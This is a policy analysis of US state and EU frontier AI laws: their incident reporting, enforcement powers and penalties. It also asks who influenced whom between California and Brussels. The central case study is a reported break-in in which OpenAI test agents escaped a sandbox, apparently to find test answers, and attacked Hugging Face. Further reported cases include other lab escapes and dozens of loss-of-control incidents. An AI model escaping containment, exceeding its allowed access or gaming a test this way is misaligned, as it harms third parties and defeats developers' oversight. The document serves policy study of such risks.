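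Better experiments could narrow this dispute. Researchers could randomly assign people to talk with a model, talk with a human campaigner or see an ordinary advertisement, and then check weeks later what they believed and how they had acted. They could also record whether people noticed the attempt to influence them and how much it cost to reach each person. If a model did no better than an advertisement, or its effect faded within days, American legislators would have little reason to add manipulation to their list. A large and lasting effect that people failed to notice would be a strong reason to add it, though legislators would still have to decide which kinds of persuasion to forbid.

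## How the rules are enforced, tested on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so American and European incident-reporting rules were likely to treat the break-in differently. It was also the first serious case for officials in both places since their frontier AI laws took effect.

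### Deadlines and recipients

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that companies might be reluctant to disclose serious incidents if no law required it, and that evidence from real incidents can help settle both political and technical disagreements.

| Law | Usual deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |
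| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In that case the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police.

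Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must explain the root cause, the chain of events and what the developer did or recommends doing in response.

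These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may meet them even if it reports well after the incident occurred.

### What officials can do

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the AI Act articles that grant them. Officials can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it if necessary (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and fine the developer (Article 101). They can also make a company take a model off the EU market. A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

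California's attorney general has fewer powers under SB 53 than the Commission has in Europe. He can sue a large frontier developer for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or for making false statements. SB 53 does not let him test a model or withdraw it. Only a court can impose a penalty, whereas in Europe the Commission decides on the fine and a company that disagrees must challenge it in court.

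The attorney general can also sue under the state's general laws on business practices and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and allow a wider range of court orders.

### What a violation could cost

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. The AI Act's maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. SB 1047 would have based its penalties on what the developer spent on computing to train the model.

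The table applies these rules to a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue and a model that took $100 million of computing to train.

| Law | Calculation | Maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Fixed amount per violation | $1 million | 0.003% |
| SB 1047, first violation | 10% of $100 million | $10 million | 0.03% |
| SB 1047, later violation | 30% of $100 million | $30 million | 0.1% |
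| EU AI Act | 3% of $30 billion | $900 million | 3% |

The company earns $1 million in about 17 minutes. California would have to prove 900 violations, and win the maximum for each, to match the largest European fine. SB 1047's penalties would have grown with the size of the training run, reaching $100 million and $300 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing. But SB 53 is stricter on a developer that only fails to publish its framework, because SB 1047 had no fine for that.

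These differences could affect whether a company reports an incident. Suppose disclosing one reportable incident would lose the company $20 million in contracts. Under SB 53, hiding it would be cheaper than disclosing it, even if the company was certain to get caught and pay the maximum fine of $1 million. In Europe, a 5 percent chance of the maximum fine would have an expected cost of $45 million. The contract loss and the probability are invented, and authorities may seldom impose the maximum. A company that hides an incident also risks its reputation and the trust of its staff, which may deter it more than a $1 million fine would.

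### The break-in

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have kept its agents off the public internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

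The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or hosted applications. It also reports that OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

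OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the break-in caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

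On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. LawAI considered it "far from clear" whether the incident would trigger mandatory reporting under the three state laws.

Snow's reading is clearly right for the three kinds that involve physical or catastrophic harm. The fourth is more debatable. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so OpenAI arguably hadn't designed it to provoke an escape. The fact that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack nobody ordered is also some evidence of greater danger. But the state would have needed to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, that the episode raised the risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and that the models were above SB 53's compute threshold.

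The next table applies each set of rules to the break-in. It counts the deadlines from 21 July, when OpenAI announced the incident, because OpenAI must have known of its agents' involvement by then.

| Rules | Status in July 2026 | Reportable? | Latest deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No, according to the state | 5 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Doubtful | 24 July | Department of Financial Services |
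| Illinois SB 315 | Not yet in force | Doubtful | 24 July | Emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU Code | Duties in force, without fines | Probably, if the AI Act covers the models | 26 July | AI Office |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Probably, if it covered the models | 24 July | Attorney general |

SB 1047 would have handled this incident better than its successor, SB 53, because it required only that an event demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, not that anyone be hurt. OpenAI could have disputed that the incident raised that risk, but its case would have been harder to make than under SB 53.

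In Europe, the Code explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches, so there is less doubt that it covers this kind of incident. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that a developer uses only for research before release. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, identified one of the two models involved as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that the Act did not apply to it. That argument would be stronger for an experimental model that nobody outside the company could use.

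Pho reported that after the break-in Scott Wiener, who sponsored both California bills, called the narrower law a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, became the first major developer to ask for changes to it, according to Constantin. OpenAI wanted California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

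That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would apparently leave out an agent that attacked only its own developer, although such an attack may be a better early warning of a model escaping control. OpenAI's agents also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, so the gap is real. Separately, OpenAI asked for stronger protection of internal systems throughout development, which might prevent such attacks, but the state would not necessarily learn of those that occurred.

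### Brussels asks questions

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, Gao reported.

Benifei's complaint points to a weakness in the system, because a regulator that hears about a serious incident at the same time as the public has no head start in protecting anyone else. The complaint does not prove that OpenAI broke a rule. A company with five days to report can lawfully publish a blog post on the first day and file its report on the fifth. Because of the Act's confidentiality rules, a member of Parliament might also not know about a report.

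The AI Office could not fine OpenAI in July because its enforcement powers began 12 days after the announcement. On 24 August, it sent developers its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", to ask about their compliance with the Act in general.

The Commission asked more pointed questions in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

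It is surprising that the Commission had to ask how many incidents there had been. If developers had been reporting every serious one, officials could have counted the reports. They may have wanted to learn about smaller incidents too, or to check that the companies had left nothing out. Or the companies may have interpreted their reporting duty narrowly, so officials had to find out afterwards what had gone unreported.

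In an open letter that Uuk summarised, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked the Commission to follow its information requests with the rest of its powers where necessary. Those powers include evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about things like compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

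The Commission has reason to start with questions, because it would have to defend any fine in court and has been able to demand evidence only since August. A developer with nothing to hide also loses little by answering. But questions will change developers' behaviour little if developers never expect an evaluation or a fine to follow.

### California sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September and served it with a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. That was less than four months after OpenAI announced the break-in, which is quick for a case of this size.

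Bonta built the case on laws other than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance statute. A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Neither the caption nor Bonta's introduction to the case mentions SB 53.

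Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their safeguards for testing, and failed to watch them properly. He says the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

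OpenAI disputes that account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. His first point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

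The older laws suit Bonta's case better in several ways. He does not have to prove that the models were above 10^26 FLOP or that their conduct increased the risk of a catastrophe. He can also seek remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not provide. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, end the alleged nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations.

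SB 53 could still become part of the case, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not comply with its own internal policies, and SB 53 makes it illegal for a large frontier developer to violate its published framework. If the policies he means are in that framework, the same facts could support a claim under either law.

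The size of any penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Under SB 53, 80 violations could have brought up to $80 million in penalties. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation of the Unfair Competition Law for each person misled, which would mean $2.5 billion per defendant if a million users were misled. Until the court chooses a method, the orders Bonta wants are a more definite threat to OpenAI than the fines.

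The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state had joined a coalition of 15 states pressing the company for transparency. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so private groups have to use other laws.

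Bonta's choice of law may also matter if Congress displaces state AI laws. The White House recommended in March that states keep their general consumer protection laws in that case, so a suit like this one might survive a federal statute that ended SB 53. OpenAI could argue, though, that a court order on how it tests models would amount to state regulation of AI development.

### The rest of the record

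Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). This was the first prominent allegation that a company had broken the law. OpenAI disputed it. The disagreement was partly about a statement that OpenAI said it had included in the model's safety report to clarify ambiguous wording in its safety framework.

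The dispute shows how a vague framework can protect the company that wrote it. If a promise has two reasonable readings, the attorney general has to prove that the company broke it under the correct one. A court ruling would also help other developers learn how precise their frameworks need to be. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public.

Official figures on incidents are also missing. Developers' reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, and the office won't begin publishing yearly summaries of anonymised totals until 2027. The summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. For now the public depends on what companies choose to disclose, what journalists find and what lawyers put in complaints. The nonprofits' suit lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised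 access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of these seems to have caused the kind of harm that SB 53 requires for most incident reports.

The figures are hard to compare. The gap between 27 and more than 80 incidents at OpenAI may come partly from different definitions, or from incidents discovered after the company published its count. A developer that looks harder for escapes will find more, so legislators who treated a high count as proof of carelessness would penalise the companies with the best monitoring. The figures would be much more useful with a common definition and the number of tests each company ran.

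Some signs suggest that companies act on their own safety rules. Fortune (2026) reported that after Astra, an upcoming model, reached a critical threshold for cyberattack ability, OpenAI paused some internal work on it until stronger security controls were in place. A safety framework should produce decisions like this. But OpenAI made the decision within weeks of an embarrassing break-in, and it had used a framework before any state required one, so it is unclear how much SB 53 contributed.

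Europe's enforcement record depends heavily on how many people the AI Office can assign to each case. Just before enforcement began, Stan put the unit responsible for evaluating models at 36 people. Soares reported 38 for the AI safety unit that month. The Code's drafters expected between 5 and 15 developers to have the strictest duties, which would leave two to seven staff for each. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. With a team of this size, the office could probably investigate one developer thoroughly, but not several at once.

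SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the EU's enforcement powers for four. In that time, the Hugging Face break-in alone was enough to expose a gap in one of SB 53's definitions, because the law did not cover the incident, at least on the state's own reading. No one can yet tell how companies respond to a penalty of $1 million or one of $900 million, because neither California under SB 53 nor the Commission under its new powers has publicly fined a frontier developer.

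The break-in is also a poor basis for judging whether the US or Europe enforces its rules better. OpenAI disclosed it before either authority forced it to, and California's strongest response came from laws that would have existed without SB 53. A case that a company tried to hide would be a better test.

California's first yearly summary should provide better evidence on reporting. If it shows no critical safety incidents for a year in which OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times, legislators will have a strong reason to broaden the definition of such incidents. Dozens of incidents in the summary would mean that officials have been learning more through SB 53 than the public could see.

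## What Europeans took from the veto, and who influenced whom

Officials from Brussels and legislators in Sacramento were discussing draft AI laws before the veto. The EU opened an office in San Francisco in 2022 under Gerard de Graaf, its envoy on digital policy. In April 2024 he went to Sacramento to discuss AI bills with Scott Wiener and other legislators. KQED reported that it was at least the sixth trip by EU officials in two months.

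De Graaf focused on three bills: Wiener's SB 1047, a bill against discrimination by automated systems, and a bill on watermarks for AI-generated images. He said that together they covered 70 to 80 percent of what the AI Act covers. His job was to promote EU policy, and his estimate measured overlap in subject matter, so it shows little about how much California had copied. He was advising legislators on all three bills, according to *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation* (Miller, 2024). He told a public hearing that the EU wanted to set the global standard for AI regulation, as it had for privacy. He also called the exchange "a two-way street" in which each side learned from the other.

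At least two of the three bills failed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The discrimination bill's author withdrew it after a committee narrowed it to employment, KQED reported.

### Praise before the veto, near silence after it

Most of the European comment on record dates from before the veto. In *A big win for the EU?*, Davies (2024) interviewed Kai Zenner, who worked on the AI Act as an adviser to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament. Zenner thought SB 1047's rules for general models were much more detailed than the Act's, and called the bill "a good update of the EU approach from 2023". He said the bill's passage would be a big win for the EU and help align rules worldwide.

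Risto Uuk, who leads EU research at the Future of Life Institute, told Davies that the Act was broader because its idea of systemic risk included structural discrimination as well as mass casualties. He also expected similar laws in several places to make international business easier. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #60*, also from the institute, summarised a Euractiv report in which some experts expected a Californian law to make the EU's rules look less like an attack on American companies.

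The Commission was more reserved in public. It monitored the bill closely and met representatives of the California Senate in early summer, according to the same newsletter. After the legislature passed the bill, Euractiv's *The Tech Brief* described the Commission's work with Californian legislators as "direct" and "intensive".

If Zenner was right, the veto was a loss for Europe, but few Europeans seem to have said so at the time. Neither the Commission nor the members of Parliament who negotiated the AI Act appear to have made a prominent statement on it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns in both Brussels and the United States, published a newsletter, *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*, that accused the companies that had lobbied against the bill of wanting to be "accountable to no one". But this was mainly an American campaign group's criticism of the governor.

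The CyberWire reported the veto and the start of drafting on the Commission's Code of Practice in the same weekly briefing. The AI Act had already been enacted by then, so California's decision could influence only how the EU worked out the law's details.

### ECIPE's argument that neither law transfers

The fullest European response came five weeks after the veto from ECIPE, a Brussels trade policy think tank. *Empires of Exceptionalism* (Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, 2024) argued that the EU had reasons for a binding AI law that California did not share.

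One reason is that the EU's top court can apply the EU's charter of rights to a national government only where EU law is involved, so the EU needs a law on social scoring if it wants to stop a member state from scoring its citizens. Another is that, without a common law, countries such as Ireland or Estonia could attract investment with looser rules, which France and Germany wanted to prevent. Europe also has a more recent history of mass surveillance and dictatorship than the United States.

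California had none of these problems, in their view, and its existing laws already covered most harmful uses of AI. For example, building a nuclear bomb is illegal whether or not the builder consults ChatGPT. They recommended that governments review their existing laws and use their executive powers and public funding before writing new rules.

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano explain the AI Act's bans and its rules for high-risk uses well, but they explain much less about the duties for frontier models, the part of the Act that resembles SB 1047. Testing a model for help with pathogens has nothing to do with social scoring by governments. Their economic reason does apply to frontier models, but it also applies to the United States, where people who want Congress to preempt state laws make much the same argument. Their criticism of SB 1047 was also partly outdated, because they said the bill would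 create a Frontier Model Division, which the August amendments had removed. They also said it addressed only "humanity-ending disasters", when $500 million in damage could be enough.

### Whether Europe would have passed SB 1047

Two years later, however, CSIS concluded that SB 1047 went much further than the AI Act in regulating general-purpose models and would probably never have been introduced in Europe. European legislators never considered requiring a shutdown capability or imposing duties on companies that supply computing power, even in the Parliament, where support for strict rules was strongest. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

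Anyone can confirm that the Act lacks those two duties. The claim about what Europeans would have thought is weaker because it relies on later comments from unnamed experts, and because Zenner had praised the bill in September 2024. But praising a Californian bill did not require Zenner to persuade 27 governments to accept a similar one. According to CSIS, those governments were reluctant from the start to regulate frontier developers, and Davies recalls that French President Emmanuel Macron argued against "punitive" regulation late in the negotiations.

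The usual picture of a strict Europe and a lax America is only partly right. SB 1047 would have demanded more of the developers it covered than the AI Act does, including yearly audits and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The AI Act covers more models and more harms, allows much larger fines and has a permanent regulator. American state legislators have proposed stricter rules than European legislators considered, but have mostly enacted lighter ones. Illinois is a partial exception because it requires independent audits, whereas the AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models and leaves external evaluation to the Code.

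Europe also retreated on liability when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal in October 2026 against lawmakers who wanted the proposal back.

Yet Europe moved closer to SB 1047 on one important point after the veto. Under the Code of July 2025, a developer may proceed with a model, even for use inside the company, only if the developer judges the risks acceptable. Article 55 of the Act contains no such rule, but SB 1047 had a similar one. The Code's drafters could have taken the idea from California, from the companies or from the experts who advised both governments.

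### Did Europe export its rules?

Many people expected the AI Act to spread through the "Brussels effect", the law professor Anu Bradford's term for the EU's influence on rules elsewhere. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because making separate products costs too much, or other legislatures may copy the rule. KQED gives the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, as the standard example. California passed a similar law that year, and more than a dozen states followed.

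There is good evidence that US state legislators copied the EU in regulating how people use AI. Miller reported that Robert Rodriguez, the sponsor of Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, told an online discussion, "well the EU is doing it, so we can do it." His working group of state legislators had heard several presentations from EU officials.

The evidence is weaker for frontier rules. *California looks to Europe to rein in AI* (Chapman, March 2024) described the state as seeking inspiration from Europe. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano also say the AI Act inspired SB 1047, but they don't identify a provision that Wiener took from it. Some influence is possible, since EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced the bill. But the bill's shutdown duty and its checks on computing customers cannot have come from the Act if nobody had seriously considered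 them in the EU.

California took its compute threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, not from Europe. CSIS says the order also gave the EU's negotiators a benchmark, although they chose a figure ten times lower.

De Graaf's EU office did help two California legislators define artificial intelligence. But one of the legislators, Tom Umberg, told CalMatters that his committee's definition also drew on federal agencies and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Matching definitions in California and Europe would therefore not show that California copied Europe.

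EU rules can also spread through companies, and this route has more potential for frontier models than for most products. Developers sell the same model everywhere, so a developer that runs a test for the AI Office also learns something about its American product. But the reports it files in Brussels need not reach anyone in America. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano cite Meta, which withheld an advanced model from the EU in 2024, and Apple, which delayed its AI features there.

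### Did California set the pattern?

California's influence on other states is much easier to show. New York's original RAISE Act used SB 1047's main test, 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, even though Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 nine months before New York's legislature passed RAISE. New York then replaced the act's text with one copied largely from SB 53. SB 53 lowered the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 to 50, and CSIS traces the same change in New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill. Legislators in several states are unlikely to have picked the same arbitrary number independently.

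The states had practical reasons to copy, since a second law with the same wording is easier for companies to follow and for its sponsor to defend. Kohler and Klaus note that California had already influenced the rest of the country on carbon emissions and digital privacy.

California may have influenced Europe too. In an August article for Fortune, Bengio (2024) called SB 1047 a "crucial, light touch and measured first step". According to the Future of Life Institute, he also recommended that the EU draw on the bill when implementing the AI Act. Shortly after the veto, he became chair of the group that drafted the Code's measures for reducing risk.

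That makes him the most plausible link between SB 1047 and the Code's rule on unacceptable risk. But the Code had several chairs and hundreds of participants, and the final text lets some developers skip the external evaluation he favoured. Without drafts or minutes that show who proposed the rule, his part in it remains a reasonable guess.

### Did the same people and companies shape both?

CSIS rejects the Brussels effect as the main explanation and prefers "coevolution". It argues that the laws developed together between late 2023 and 2025 because many of the same experts, campaign groups and companies advised each government. Besides Bengio, it names Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and a co-author of the California Report. It also says that some of the campaign groups shared philanthropic funders.

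Bommasani could have carried ideas between the two projects, but his two roles alone do not show that he did. The Code's transparency chapter is mainly about technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on a model. SB 53's safety frameworks correspond to the Safety and Security chapter, which other people drafted.

Shared advisers also cannot explain why the laws differ. The EU's rules cover harmful manipulation and the American states' laws do not, although lawmakers in both places heard from many of the same people. Local politics must have determined which suggestions each government adopted.

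The companies' own practices are better evidence. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047 and well before the Code existed. Leading developers also made voluntary promises at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. SB 1047's supporters wanted to make those promises binding. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford University study that found a great deal of alignment between published company frameworks and the Code's safety measures.

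Legislators mostly kept what developers already did and dropped what they did not, as would be expected if company practice shaped the laws. Safety frameworks became law in three states, while the shutdown duty and the ban on risky releases disappeared from state law. Illinois's audits are the main exception. California did not simply adopt the model law that Anthropic proposed while the states were debating their bills. SB 53 also makes developers describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, which Anthropic's draft did not cover.

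Even so, the companies made their promises at meetings that governments had organised, when they could see regulation coming. Some of what looks like industry influence on the law may be companies responding to laws they expected.

The table traces five features to the earliest clear source for each.

| Feature | Earliest clear source | Where it appeared next |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Biden's executive order, October 2023 | SB 1047, SB 53, New York, Illinois |
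| Written safety framework | Company practice, 2023 | SB 1047, Seoul commitments, EU Code, three state laws |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | SB 1047, February 2024 | A pending federal bill |
| Threshold of 50 casualties | SB 53, September 2025 | New York, Illinois |
| Special duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | EU AI Act | Colorado |

Each explanation fits some of these features. Europe's influence is clearest in Colorado, California's in New York and Illinois, and the companies' in the safety frameworks. The shared experts probably mattered most in shaping which proposals legislators considered, while industry opposition strongly influenced which ones passed.

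### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Drafting records would be the most helpful evidence of who influenced whom. Emails between the EU's San Francisco office and Wiener's staff could show whether Europeans suggested particular changes to SB 1047. The Code's working papers could show whether its drafters consulted the bill. Historians of a law usually rely on such records because people who took part tend to remember having more influence than they did.

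Researchers could also check whether the texts share odd phrases, arbitrary numbers or mistakes. Two legislatures may independently decide that developers should test their models, but they are unlikely to invent the same unusual definition. Researchers would also have to check company frameworks and the OECD's documents, or they might mistake a common source for copying between legislatures.

California could soon provide a test of the Brussels effect, when its Department of Technology recommends whether to update SB 53's definitions. If the state lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations, it would match the EU's figure. Anthropic has also proposed 10^25, so the department's stated reasons would be better evidence of EU influence than the number itself.

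External evaluation is another test of influence, since many experts want it and much of the industry has resisted making it compulsory. If states require it despite that resistance, experts have more influence than the record so far suggests. If states require it only after most developers already do it voluntarily, company practice is the better explanation.

### What each side now wants from the other

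The EU wants American help with rules it cannot enforce alone, since most leading developers are American. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). In October another commissioner, Jozef Síkela, told the European Parliament that the EU wanted to cooperate on evaluating models, verification and AI security. Soares found broad support there for working with both the United States and China, but disagreement about how far governments should regulate.

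The Trump administration mostly wants the EU to stop penalising American technology companies. After the Commission fined Google in July under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, Trump called the penalties "illegal" and threatened tariffs (Echikson and Bologa, 2026, *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*). That dispute did not concern frontier AI, but it could make the Commission more cautious about fining an American developer under the AI Act, since Trump might retaliate in the same way.

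The administration has also resisted cooperation on safety. This autumn France proposed that the G7 coordinate its evaluations of advanced models and share information on risks and incidents through a new working group. Echikson and Bologa report that the administration blocked the plan.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, and the EU renewed its push for a global agreement. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss worldwide AI rules with the new Congress but did not expect quick results, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of a cross-border incident that is likely to happen again.

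Many Democrats campaigned for AI safety rules, so Congress may move closer to Europe on domestic law. An international agreement is harder, because the president conducts foreign policy and can veto bills. Javier Carbonell of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, warned that losing Congress might make Trump more active abroad. Uuk reports that civil society groups have asked EU leaders to back a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Washington's response to the French plan suggests it would oppose the Canadian proposal too.

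Sharing incident reports would be a smaller step that would not require either side to change its thresholds or list of harms. It would need rules on secrecy, because the AI Act protects the confidentiality of what developers file and the American government classifies its cyber tests. It would also need American officials who receive such reports. No federal law currently requires developers to submit them, so the AI Office's most useful partners may be the state agencies in California, New York and Illinois.
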